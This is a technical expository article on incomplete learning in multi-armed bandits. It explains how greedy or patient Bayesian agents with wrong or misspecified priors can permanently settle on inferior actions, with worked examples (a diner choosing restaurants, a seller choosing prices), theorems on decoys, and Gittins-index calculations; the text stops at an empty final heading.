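# Incomplete learning: how greedy Bayesian agents with wrong priors settle on inferior actions

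## An agent that learns only from its own choices

Incomplete learning is a failure that can occur even when an agent reasons correctly from everything it has seen. The agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so if it comes to favour an inferior action, it may keep taking that action and never collect the evidence that would correct it. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, use the term for the case where an agent that goes on choosing forever has a positive probability of taking the best action only finitely often. Economists, bandit theorists and researchers on idealised "universal" agents have all proved results of this kind.

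Developers now train language models by scoring the answers the models produce and reinforcing those that score well, so such a model also learns only from the answers it happens to try. How far do the proofs about simpler agents apply to it, and can it permanently fail to learn a good answer because it almost never produces that answer?

### The bandit problem

Suppose a diner eats out every Friday in a town with two restaurants. She has gone to the bistro for years and knows that about half of its meals are good. The noodle bar has just opened. She tries it once, gets a bad meal, and eats at the bistro every Friday from then on. Perhaps the noodle bar is the better restaurant and the cook was ill that night. She will never find out, because she learns nothing about the noodle bar by eating at the bistro.

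Her situation is a bandit problem with two arms. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm picks one of several options (arms) in each round and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm's rewards come from a fixed probability distribution. The distributions are hidden, and each round reveals only the chosen arm's reward. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently.

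That last condition, which Slivkins calls bandit feedback, is the main reason the agent can settle on an inferior action. A news site that shows a visitor one headline learns whether the visitor clicked on it, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. An investor who puts a dollar into one stock gets full feedback, because he can look up how all the others did that day. He can therefore discover that another stock did better without ever buying it.

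The diner's prior is the probability she assigns to each possible quality of the noodle bar before her first visit. After the meal, Bayes' rule turns this prior into her updated belief, the posterior. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis about quality by the probability of her meal under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Her bad meal raises the probability that the kitchen is poor, and her expectation for the noodle bar falls below the bistro's. A bad meal is evidence of a bad kitchen, and she has given it the right weight.

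Regret measures what her habit costs. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$R(T) = \mu^{*}\,T - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t),$$

where $\mu^{*}$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu(a_t)$ that of the arm she chose in round $t$. Suppose that 70% of the noodle bar's meals are in fact good. Each Friday at the bistro then costs her 0.2 of a good meal on average, and 500 Fridays cost about 100 good meals. Her one visit to the noodle bar adds no regret at all, bad as the meal was, because the formula counts the average quality of the choice and ignores luck. The shape of the curve matters more than its height. Slivkins proves that an algorithm which keeps trying both arms until the data clearly separate them holds its expected regret to something like the logarithm of $T$. The diner's regret grows in a straight line.

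To do better, she would have to explore, which means choosing the noodle bar for what she might learn there even though the bistro looks better tonight. Exploring gives up immediate reward, and Leike (2016) stresses in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that it can also lead into traps from which the agent cannot recover. A robot might drive off a cliff, for example, though the diner risks only one dinner.

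Whether exploring is worth the reward it may give up depends on how much later rewards count. A discount function expresses this by giving later rewards smaller weights. In the most common form, geometric discounting, each reward's weight is a fixed fraction of the previous one's. If that fraction is 0.9, the next seven meals carry just over half of the total weight, but if it is 0.99, it takes the next 69 meals to reach half. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, call the stretch of time that matters the effective horizon. Its length stays constant under geometric discounting but grows as the agent ages under some other discount functions.

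A greedy, or myopic, agent always takes the action with the highest expected immediate reward under its current beliefs, as the diner does. A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected long-run reward under its prior, so it also considers the value of information. For example, one more visit to the noodle bar might reveal a better place to eat every Friday for years. A Bayes-optimal diner with a long horizon may well go back a few times. If those meals are bad too, she may also stop, once the expected benefit of another try no longer outweighs the worse meal she expects that night. She can be unlucky and stop too soon, but she knowingly accepted the risk of incomplete learning, and under her prior she was right to do so.

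### Forecasters and agents

For a forecaster who uses Bayes' rule, a bad prior does only limited harm. A weather forecaster announces a probability of rain and then sees whether it rains, whatever the announcement was. Suppose the forecaster's score is the sum, over all days, of $-\log_2$ of the probability given to what happened, so that lower is better. A Bayesian forecaster's probability for any run of weather is a weighted average over all the hypotheses, so if the true hypothesis has prior weight $w$, that probability is at least $w$ times the probability under the true hypothesis. Taking logarithms shows that the forecaster's total score can exceed that of a rival who knew the truth from the start by at most $\log_2(1/w)$. With a prior weight of one in a thousand, this bound is just under ten bits, however many days the forecaster continues.

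The best-known forecaster of this type is Ray Solomonoff's, which starts from a universal prior that gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, recall that on any deterministic computable sequence of zeros and ones, it makes at most a fixed multiple of as many errors as the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Changing the universal prior changes the number of errors only by a constant.

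An agent has the same protection, but only for what it observes. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI combines a universal prior with a planner. Leike and Hutter note that it learns to predict the value of its own actions, but in general not the value of actions it does not take. Similarly, the diner can learn to predict bistro dinners perfectly and still be wrong about noodles. Data produced by the learner's own current way of acting is usually called on-policy data.

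This is because Bayes' rule compares two hypotheses only by the probabilities they gave to what happened. If two hypotheses agree about the bistro but disagree about the noodle bar, they give every bistro dinner the same probability. Each dinner therefore multiplies the odds between them by exactly one, and after 500 Fridays the odds are the same as they were after the single visit.

Leike also distinguishes learning from acting. Learning is passive, and Solomonoff's method solves it in theory given unlimited computing power, but the question of what is optimal for acting remained open. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, likewise argues that AIXI is difficult to prove optimal because it is an active agent. "Greedy" in that title has a looser sense than the one defined above. It means that AIXI adds no exploration beyond what maximises expected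 reward under its prior. AIXI still plans ahead and counts the value of information, so it is Bayes-optimal and not greedy in the stricter sense. Lattimore and Hutter found it somewhat surprising that AIXI eventually stops exploring, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploration and exploitation in a principled way.

The errors that survive in an agent are mostly underestimates, because it keeps choosing the options it overrates until experience corrects it, but avoids the ones it underrates. If the diner's first noodle dinner had been a lucky one from a bad kitchen, she would have gone back, and later meals would have corrected her impression. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this bias the hot stove effect and offer it as an explanation for behaviour that others attribute to risk aversion or a dislike of change. Denrell, in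 *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even when the learner samples the disfavoured option less often rather than dropping it altogether.

People show this effect in some experiments but not others. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, treat it as the most notable of the lasting biases that develop when people choose repeatedly from experience. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, gave participants two bags of coloured balls with identical contents. The first 16 draws, 12 from one bag and 4 from the other, were rigged to make one bag seem better, and then participants chose freely. When the good outcome was a gain, 300 participants showed no lasting bias. When the good outcome was avoiding a loss, a second experiment found signs of a lasting bias in both people's choices and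 their estimates of the odds. An earlier experiment of the same design, which mixed gains with losses, had found a lasting bias where good outcomes were frequent. Because the bags were identical, nobody lost anything by sticking to one, so these experiments measure whether a false belief survives, not regret. People also sometimes choose out of curiosity, giving up some reward to do so, which a greedy agent never does.

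### Three causes of failure

The diner may be stuck at the bistro because of how she chooses, because her prior gave the truth too little weight, or because her prior left the truth out. She behaves the same way in each case, but the remedies differ.

A wrong prior makes matters worse, but the greedy rule can fail even with a correct one, meaning that the true average rewards are drawn from the distribution the agent starts with. Banihashem and colleagues study a stream of customers who each read all earlier reviews and pick whichever product looks best, which amounts to a single greedy agent. They prove that, with a correct prior, the probability that no customer ever tries the initially less promising arm is at least the gap between the two arms' prior expected rewards. If one arm starts with an expected reward of 0.6 and the other with 0.5, there is at least a 10% chance that nobody ever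 tries the second. Often the untried arm is not the better one, so ignoring it does no harm. But if the prior gives every combination of average rewards at least some minimum probability density, expected regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

The greedy rule does not always fail, either. Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it does well when customers differ enough that their varied circumstances provide the needed exploration, under strong assumptions about how rewards are structured, and when a great many arms are nearly as good as the best.

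A prior that gives the truth too little weight is a different fault, and it can be thought of as imagined experience. For Beta distributions, a common family of priors on a success rate, the correspondence is exact, because the prior matches what an agent with no initial opinion would believe after a certain number of observations. If the diner starts as though she had already eaten twenty bad meals at the noodle bar and no good ones, she expects about one meal in 22 to be good. Someone who saw a report of every meal served there, 70% of them good, would need around fifty reports before expecting better than even odds of a good meal. The prior only delays that observer's learning, but the diner receives no reports, and with such low expectations even a patient, Bayes-optimal diner might never think a visit worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point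 about AIXI, which never comes to act optimally under a badly chosen universal prior, and adds that a good exploration component can ease the problem. One such component is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true.

A misspecified prior gives the true environment probability zero. Suppose a diner is certain that a kitchen serves either only good meals or only bad ones, when in fact 70% of the meals at the noodle bar are good. After one bad meal there, she is sure that every later meal would be bad, so however patient she is, she expects to learn nothing from a second visit. Full feedback would not help her either, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, and the forecaster's bound of $\log_2(1/w)$ becomes infinite when $w$ is zero. If she did return and had a good meal, Bayes' rule could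 not tell her what to believe, because she had given that event probability zero. Less extreme cases, in which every hypothesis is false but none is refuted outright, are harder to notice because the agent can keep updating without any sign that something is wrong.

The theory of universal agents mostly excludes this case by assuming that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment. Leike makes this assumption for a countable class of environments, and considers it rather weak when the class is as large as that of all computable environments. Economists who study misspecified beliefs usually work with much smaller sets of hypotheses, and their main question is whether beliefs converge at all.

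## Theorems on greedy agents choosing between a few options

A short calculation gives the exact probability that a greedy diner ends up at the bistro for good, which depends on her prior in a simple way.

### A safe arm and a risky arm

Treat the bistro as a safe arm that always pays 0.5, and the noodle bar as a risky arm that pays 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The agent knows what the safe arm pays. Its prior on the risky arm's success rate is Beta($a$, $b$), where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers. This prior has mean $a/(a+b)$, and it is easy to update, because each success adds one to $a$ and each failure adds one to $b$. Suppose the agent takes the risky arm whenever it expects a success rate of at least 0.5. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, it carries on as long as

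$$\frac{a+s}{a+b+s+f} \ge \frac{1}{2}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad f - s \le a - b.$$

If $a$ is less than $b$, this condition fails before the first try, and the agent never tries the risky arm. This happens to the diner with a prior of Beta(1, 21), who starts as though she had already eaten twenty bad noodle dinners. If $a$ is at least $b$, the agent abandons the risky arm the first time that failures exceed successes by $a-b+1$. From then on it chooses only the safe arm, which gives it no new information, so it never switches back.

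The lead of successes over failures is a random walk that moves up one step with probability 0.7 and down one step with probability 0.3. Let $h$ be the probability that the walk ever gets one step below where it started. It may step down at once, with probability 0.3. Otherwise it steps up first and then has two steps to come down, each of which it manages with probability $h$. So

$$h = 0.3 + 0.7h^2,$$

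which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. The walk drifts upwards, so it is not certain to come down, and $h$ must be 3/7. To get $a-b+1$ steps below its start, the walk has to make that many one-step descents in succession, so

$$\Pr(\text{the agent abandons the better arm}) = \left(\tfrac{3}{7}\right)^{a-b+1}.$$

This is 43% for the uniform prior Beta(1, 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely, 18% for Beta(3, 2), and about 3% for Beta(5, 2). Most of these failures happen almost immediately. With the uniform prior, a bad first try accounts for 30 of the 43 percentage points, and agents that give up do so after 2.5 tries on average.

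The formula depends only on the difference between $a$ and $b$, so a more confident prior does not necessarily make the agent less likely to abandon the better arm. Beta(50, 50) is far more confident than Beta(1, 1), but both have a mean of 0.5, exactly at the threshold. A single early failure can push either mean below it, and both agents abandon the better arm 43% of the time.

### Correct priors

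This example fixes the truth in advance, whereas the theorem of Banihashem and colleagues on correct priors, mentioned earlier, averages over all the truths that the prior allows. If arm 1's prior expected reward exceeds arm 2's by $D$, then with probability at least $D$ the agent never tries arm 2. Mark Sellke found the proof, which takes a few lines.

Let $Z_t$ be the amount by which the agent, given all it has seen before round $t$, expects arm 1 to beat arm 2. $Z_t$ starts at $D$, and the agent takes arm 2 only when $Z_t$ is zero or below. If the agent's prior is correct, the expected value of $Z_{t+1}$, given what the agent has seen before round $t$, is $Z_t$. A sequence with this property is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's fortune in a fair game. By the optional stopping theorem, no rule for leaving a fair game within a fixed number of rounds changes the gambler's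 expected fortune.

Now stop the sequence in the first round in which the agent takes arm 2, or after $T$ rounds if it never does, and call the stopping round $\tau$. The expected value of $Z_\tau$ is still $D$. Where the agent took arm 2, $Z_\tau$ is at most 0. Where it did not, $Z_\tau$ is at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Hence

$$D = \mathbb{E}[Z_\tau] \le 0\cdot\Pr(\text{arm 2 tried}) + 1\cdot\Pr(\text{arm 2 never tried}).$$

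The same bound holds for every $T$, so it also covers an endless run. The proof does not depend on the arms being unrelated, so the theorem applies even when results on arm 1 carry information about arm 2. The bound is usually far from tight. Equality would hold only if every agent that never tries arm 2 ended up certain that arm 1 yields 1 and arm 2 yields 0.

If, under the prior, arm 2 always pays exactly 0.1 less than arm 1, the agent never tries it and loses nothing. Regret can grow in proportion to time only if arm 2 has some chance of being the better arm when the agent ignores it. This condition is easy to meet when the arms are independent, because pulling arm 1 teaches the agent nothing about arm 2. In *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024), Slivkins shows that regret for independent arms is linear whenever each arm's prior has a positive density everywhere between 0 and 1.

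For example, if the prior is Beta(3, 2) for arm 1 and uniform for arm 2, the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, and $D$ is 0.1. Arm 1's true average exceeds 0.902 with probability 5%. The agent ignores arm 2 with probability at least 10%, so with probability at least 5% it ignores arm 2 while arm 1's average is below 0.902. In those cases arm 2 still has its original 4.9% chance of averaging more than 0.951, which would mean a loss of at least 0.049 per round. Multiplying 5%, 4.9% and 0.049 gives a guaranteed expected loss of about 0.00012 per round, or one lost success in roughly 8,000 rounds. The true loss is much larger, since this counts only the cases where arm 2 is nearly perfect. But the guaranteed loss per round never shrinks with time, whereas the average loss per round of a good bandit algorithm falls towards zero.

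### Starting with data

An agent that collects some data on both arms before it turns greedy can still settle on the worse one. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives an example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, in which an agent without a prior tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the higher average so far. With probability 0.01, the good arm fails on its trial and the bad arm succeeds. The good arm's average is then 0 and the bad arm's average stays above 0 forever, so the agent never returns to the good arm.

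With more initial samples, this particular accident becomes very unlikely. If the good arm succeeds 52% of the time, the chance that 100 samples all fail is about $10^{-32}$. Bandit theorists had believed for decades that greedy choice fails much more often than that, but Banihashem and colleagues knew of no general proof before their own. They show that if each arm gets $N_0$ initial samples and the gap between the arms is no larger than about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the probability that the agent never takes the good arm again is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. Quadrupling the initial data therefore only halves this lower bound.

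The failure occurs when the good arm starts with a low average and the bad arm's average never falls far enough for the agent to switch. Suppose the arms succeed 52% and 50% of the time and the agent starts with $N_0 = 100$ samples of each. The average of 100 samples typically misses the truth by about 0.05, so the good arm can easily start with an average of 0.45. The bad arm's average must then stay above some line between 0.45 and 0.5 in every later round. An average becomes steadier as samples accumulate, so nearly all the risk of crossing the line comes in the early rounds. The probability of never crossing it is at least proportional to the line's distance below 0.5, which gives the bound its factor of $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. If the gap between the arms is large compared with the sampling error, the good arm rarely starts so badly, and the bound falls exponentially in $N_0$ times the squared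 gap.

Banihashem and colleagues also consider agents that may give an arm any score in a confidence interval around its average, with half-width $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ after $n$ samples. Whichever scores they choose, such agents fail with probability at least $e^{-O(\eta)}$, where $O(\eta)$ means at most a constant times $\eta$. A fixed amount of optimism therefore lowers the failure rate but does not eliminate it. The standard algorithm UCB1 scores each arm by the top of its interval and succeeds because its $\eta$ grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Pessimistic agents do no better than agents that use the averages. When many agents share their results, however, a small fraction of sufficiently optimistic ones can greatly reduce everyone's regret, because the others see what the optimists find. In simulations with success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, and of 0.51 and 0.49, failures were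 frequent within 1,000 rounds, and more frequent the less optimistic the agents were.

These results extend to Bayesian agents whose Beta priors are unrelated to the truth. Let $M$, the strength of the prior, be the larger of the two arms' values of $a+b$. A Bayesian agent of this kind behaves like one of the agents above with $\eta$ of order $M/\sqrt{N_0}$, so the lower bound on its failure probability shrinks as the prior gets stronger.

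An agent with a strong wrong prior can be certain to fail, even though the lower bound on the failure probability is negligible for strong priors. The bound is this small because it must hold for every prior of a given strength, including those that favour the good arm. In the example of the safe and risky arms, Beta(70, 30) and Beta(30, 70) both have strength 100. With the first prior, the agent abandons the risky arm with probability $(3/7)^{41}$, less than one in a thousand trillion. With the second, it never tries the risky arm, so it is certain to fail.

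### Decoys

Agents often know something about how their options are related. A shop that sells well at £9 and at £11 will probably sell well at £10. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) determine exactly when such knowledge keeps a greedy agent from settling on an inferior arm. The agent has a finite list of reward functions, each giving an average reward for every arm, and the true function is on the list. In each round the agent picks the function with the smallest squared error on its data and takes that function's best arm. If the noise is normally distributed, as the paper assumes, the chosen function is the one that a Bayesian with equal prior weights would find most probable.

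Suppose the diner considers three hypotheses, the first of which is true.

| Hypothesis | Bistro | Noodle bar | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good noodles (true) | 0.5 | 0.7 | Noodle bar |
| Bad noodles | 0.5 | 0.3 | Bistro |
| Good bistro | 0.6 | 0.3 | Bistro |

If she believes in the good bistro, she eats there, finds that its dinners average 0.5 and not 0.6, and eventually drops the hypothesis. If she believes in bad noodles, she also eats at the bistro, but now her dinners average exactly what she expected. This hypothesis is a decoy: a false function whose best arm is inferior in truth and pays exactly what the false function predicts. In symbols, $f_{\text{dec}}$ is a decoy for the true function $f^{*}$ if

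$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^{*}(a_{\text{dec}}) < f^{*}(a^{*}),$$

where $a_{\text{dec}}$ is the best arm according to $f_{\text{dec}}$ and $a^{*}$ is the truly best arm.

The opposite condition is self-identifiability. An inferior arm is self-identifiable if knowing its true average is enough to tell that it is inferior, because every function on the list that gives it this average gives some other arm a higher one. The bistro is not self-identifiable, since an average of 0.5 is consistent with both good and bad noodles. It would be self-identifiable without the bad-noodles hypothesis, because an average of 0.5 would then imply that the noodle bar is better. A problem is self-identifiable if all its inferior arms are, which is equivalent to having no decoy.

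The main theorem shows that if the problem is self-identifiable, the greedy agent's expected regret grows at most logarithmically with time, whatever data it starts with. An agent that keeps taking an inferior arm learns that arm's average accurately, and the arm is then not the best one under any function that still fits. The theorem also shows that if there is a decoy and the agent starts with one sample of each arm, then with positive probability it takes the decoy's best arm in every later round, so expected regret grows linearly. This happens when the initial samples of the other arms are close to their averages under the decoy and the observed average of the decoy's best arm stays close to its true average.

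If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as in the paper, the diner's first noodle dinner has a 42% chance of scoring below 0.5, and so closer to 0.3 than to 0.7. If it does, the bad-noodles hypothesis fits her data better than the good-noodles one, and no number of bistro dinners can change this, because both hypotheses make the same predictions about the bistro. The theorem's general lower bound on the probability of permanent failure is much weaker. It has the form $e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2)}$, where $K$ is the number of arms and $\Gamma$ is the smallest difference between the decoy and any other function on an arm where they disagree. Here $K$ is 2 and $\Gamma$ is 0.1, so the exponent is −200 times some constant. The theorem determines whether permanent failure is possible, but gives little indication of how often it happens.

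The risk to the agent also depends on which hypothesis is true. If the noodles are bad, the same list of hypotheses is harmless, because a diner who overrates them goes to the noodle bar and learns that they are bad.

Slivkins and colleagues find decoys for almost all instances of several families of bandit problems. Suppose an agent has to choose a number between 0 and 1, and knows that its reward follows an upside-down parabola of known width but unknown position and height. If the true curve is $0.8-(x-0.5)^2$, the best choice is 0.5, which gives a reward of 0.8. An agent that settles on 0.3 gets 0.76, exactly what it would expect if the curve were $0.76-(x-0.3)^2$, with its peak at 0.3. A seller looking for the best price on a demand line of unknown slope can have the same problem. If the agent knows only that similar options have similar rewards, it can construct a decoy for almost any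 inferior option by supposing that rewards fall in every direction from that option as fast as the assumed similarity allows.

The authors also show that in a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm achieves sublinear regret as long as it stops taking arms that its data have shown to be inferior, so greedy choice deserves little credit when it succeeds. They extend part of the theorem to infinite lists of functions, where an agent may appear to be still learning because its best-fitting function keeps changing forever, even though its choice of arm stays the same.

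### Where greedy choice does well

These negative theorems seem to conflict with how well greedy choice performs in practice. Jedor and colleagues cite a large empirical comparison of algorithms for contextual bandits, problems in which the agent receives some information about the situation before each choice. Greedy choice came a very close second. There are good theoretical reasons for such results, and they show what the negative theorems leave out.

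One reason is that situations vary. Suppose the diner wants soup on some Fridays, and goes to the noodle bar on those nights because its soup is the best in town. She learns about the kitchen without intending to explore. Whether this helps her judge the noodles depends on how the two dishes are related. In the linear case, each arm has a list of features in each round, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with the same unknown weights every time. Slivkins and colleagues prove that there is no decoy if each arm's features vary independently of the other arms' and in enough different directions. The agent's own rewards then determine all the weights, whatever policy it follows, including those that matter for the arms it has been avoiding. Earlier work they cite found that small random variations in the features are enough, with a regret bound that improves as the variations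 get larger.

This protection fails if one arm depends on a feature that no other arm has. The agent can then hold a false belief about that feature's weight forever, because choosing the other arms never tests it. The protection also fails if the agent knows only that similar situations have similar rewards. The agent may then learn little about noodles on one Friday from choosing soup on another, and almost every problem has a decoy again. Varied situations help only when the agent can use what it learns in one situation to draw precise conclusions about very different ones.

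Another reason is that there may be many good arms. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, study an agent that tries each of $k$ arms once and then always takes the one with the highest average reward. An unlucky start may make the agent abandon an excellent arm, but if there are enough excellent arms, at least one will probably avoid this. They bound the risk of abandoning a single excellent arm with Lundberg's inequality, a result from insurance mathematics on the probability that a company with a profitable business goes bankrupt. The inequality extends the random-walk calculation above to steps of any size.

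To illustrate their bound, suppose each arm either succeeds or fails, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. If an arm's success rate is at least 0.9, there is at least a 20% chance that its running average never falls below 0.8. One arm in ten is that good, so each arm has at least a 2% chance of being that good and never averaging below 0.8. The chance that no arm does both is therefore at most 96% with two arms, 13% with 100 arms, and 0.2% with 300 arms. If at least one arm does both, the agent never settles on an arm with an average below 0.8. Choosing $k$ close to the square root of the number of rounds gives regret that no algorithm can improve on by more than logarithmic factors. In simulations with features from a letter-recognition data set, greedy choice did well with 300 arms and substantially worse with 8.

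Jedor and colleagues obtain a similar bound without assuming a prior. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the regret over $T$ rounds with $K$ arms is at most

$$T e^{-N_\varepsilon \varepsilon^2/2} + 3\varepsilon T + \frac{6K}{\varepsilon} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k,$$

where $N_\varepsilon$ is the number of arms within $\varepsilon$ of the best and $\Delta_k$ is the amount by which arm $k$ falls short of the best. The first term is the risk of losing all the good arms, and it becomes small only if there are many of them. With a fixed handful of arms, one of the first two terms always grows in proportion to $T$, and the bound promises nothing useful. Even with many arms, the advantage of greedy choice over algorithms that explore is greatest over short runs, when an exploring algorithm is still paying for its initial tests.

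These results do not contradict the theorems on two arms, because they concern agents that can lose a good option and still have another nearly as good. They also assume that the agent tries every arm once, which it may not do if its prior decides where it starts. *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026) examines a variant that skips this initial round and usually picks an arm with a high score. The proposed guarantee relies on priors that differ between arms and so indicate which to try first. When every arm has the same middling prior, the untried arms look alike, and the method fails in the paper's experiments. If the shared prior is optimistic instead, an arm that disappoints looks worse than the untried ones, so the agent keeps trying new arms.

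### Agents who explore a little

Most people, unlike a greedy agent, plan at least a few choices ahead. Someone using an image generator may try several prompts, keep the best picture, and tell others which prompts worked. If thousands of users each explore a little for their own benefit, one might expect them to explore enough together.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, prove that letting each user make several choices typically does not prevent learning failures. In their model, each user sees the results of all earlier users, then makes $m$ choices in a row between two arms, planned optimally under a correct prior. Users may care about the sum of their rewards, the best one or the worst one, among other possibilities. They can also skip a round, and each try takes a little effort. For every fixed $m$, if this effort is small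 enough, then with positive probability the arm with the lower prior expectation is better by some margin but users try it only a few times in total. With a uniform prior on that arm and episodes of five choices, the theorem's limit is five tries, however many users follow. The users' combined expected regret therefore grows linearly with the number of users.

The proof shows that the neglected arm can fall so far behind that even $m-1$ successes in a row would not bring it level with the other arm. No user then has a reason to start with it, because the episode would end before a run of successes could make it the better choice. A few early failures are enough to put the arm that far behind, provided that the other arm's results stay good. The next user has the same beliefs and the same short horizon, and so makes the same decision.

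The exceptions depend on exploration being free. Suppose tries cost nothing, users cannot skip, and only the best result counts. A user whose first try succeeds then has nothing left to gain or lose, and chooses at random between the arms for the rest of the episode. These random choices supply enough data for later users to find the better arm. If tries have even a tiny cost and users can stop, those who succeed no longer provide this data.

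The guaranteed probability of failure falls exponentially as episodes get longer, but no one has proved how fast the true probability falls. The true probability can stay above zero even for an agent that plans ahead forever, since Michael Rothschild proved in 1974 that a patient seller can also settle on the wrong price.

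## Theorems and simulations on patient agents and price-setting sellers

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who can charge one of two prices and does not know what share of customers would buy at either. He treated this as a bandit problem whose arms are the prices. The seller discounts future revenue geometrically and follows the Bayes-optimal policy, not a greedy one, over an endless stream of customers. With positive probability, she still ends up charging the less profitable price forever.

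Suppose the seller knows that every customer buys at £5 but does not know what share buys at £10. The true share is 70%, so £10 is the better price, bringing in £7 per customer on average. Measured in units of £10, these are the safe and risky arms of the previous section, where a greedy agent with a uniform prior abandoned the better arm 43% of the time. How much planning ahead improves on that depends on when a patient seller gives up on the £10 price.

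### The Gittins index

John Gittins and D. M. Jones showed in 1974 that an agent planning for several arms can assess each one separately, without considering every combination of their results, provided that the arms are independent and discounting is geometric. Scully and Terenin (2025) explain the intuition in *The Gittins Index* as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

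The equivalent is easiest to define with an imaginary safe arm, as in Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*. Let the agent choose in each round between the risky arm and a safe arm that always pays $\lambda$. As in the earlier calculation, the agent never returns from the safe arm, so taking it amounts to retiring. The Gittins index of the risky arm is the value of $\lambda$ at which the agent is indifferent between retiring now and trying the risky arm at least once more. For an arm that succeeds or fails, with current belief Beta($a$, $b$), let $V(a,b)$ be the most that the agent can expect to gain over retiring at once. Then

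$$V(a,b) = \max\left\{\frac{a}{a+b}-\lambda+\gamma\left[\frac{a}{a+b}V(a+1,b)+\frac{b}{a+b}V(a,b+1)\right],\; 0\right\},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight of each reward as a fraction of the one before. The index is the smallest $\lambda$ for which $V(a,b)$ is zero. A computer can find it by guessing $\lambda$, working backwards from a distant round, and narrowing the range of guesses by half each time. A Bayes-optimal agent always takes the arm with the highest index.

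*Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) tabulates the index for three discount factors. The entries are total discounted rewards, and multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ gives rewards per round. The paper gives the following values for the £10 price under a uniform prior, again in units of £10.

| Results at £10 so far | Expected reward | Index, $\gamma=0.5$ | Index, $\gamma=0.75$ | Index, $\gamma=0.9$ |
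|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.559 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| 1 refusal | 0.333 | 0.376 | 0.426 | 0.5001 |
| 2 refusals | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.318 | 0.380 |
| 1 sale, 2 refusals | 0.400 | 0.430 | 0.464 | 0.516 |
| 1 sale, 3 refusals | 0.333 | 0.358 | 0.387 | 0.434 |

The index always exceeds the expected reward by the value the agent places on information. But a seller with a discount factor of 0.75 still goes back to £5 as soon as refusals exceed sales by one, as a greedy seller does, and so abandons the better price 43% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, her index after a first refusal is barely high enough for her to continue, and she gives up when refusals exceed sales by two. The same rule holds after many customers. When her belief is Beta($n$, $n$), her index is about $0.42/n$ above 0.5. Being one refusal behind lowers her expectation by about $0.25/n$, which is not enough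 to make her stop, but being two behind lowers it by about $0.5/n$, which is. Her probability of abandoning the better price is therefore $(3/7)^2$, or 18%.

No amount of patience short of $\gamma = 1$ brings this to zero. Suppose that the first $m$ customers all refuse to pay £10. Another try has an expected cost of $\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{m+2}$ in immediate revenue. The most it could possibly bring is what the seller would gain if the next customer somehow revealed the exact share of buyers, an assumption Edwards also uses to get a quick upper bound on the index. From a uniform prior, that gain is

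$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{(m+2)\,2^{m+2}}.$$

The gain shrinks exponentially with the number of refusals while the cost rises towards a half, so a long enough run of refusals always makes the cost exceed the gain. With a discount factor of 0.99, four refusals in a row are always enough, and with 0.999, seven are. If 70% of customers would buy, the chance of seven refusals in a row is about one in 4,600. The risk is small for a seller this patient, but if it happens, she loses £2 on every later customer.

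The same reasoning applies to two uncertain prices. As the seller keeps charging the inferior price, that price's index approaches its true average revenue. If an early run of refusals has pushed the better price's index below the lowest value the inferior price's index ever reaches, she never charges the better price again. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended the conclusion to a general bandit model in which trying one arm leaves beliefs about the others unchanged. The optimal strategy in that model also follows the Gittins index, and discounting leads to incomplete learning.

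Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, shows that for normally distributed rewards and very patient agents, an arm's Gittins index approaches the $\gamma$-quantile of the agent's belief about the arm's average reward. An agent with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 thus scores each arm at roughly the level that it believes the arm's average reward has a 1% chance of exceeding. Patience therefore adds only a fixed amount of optimism, which Banihashem and colleagues showed is not enough to rule out permanent failure for agents that plan no further than the next round.

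### Whether stopping is a mistake

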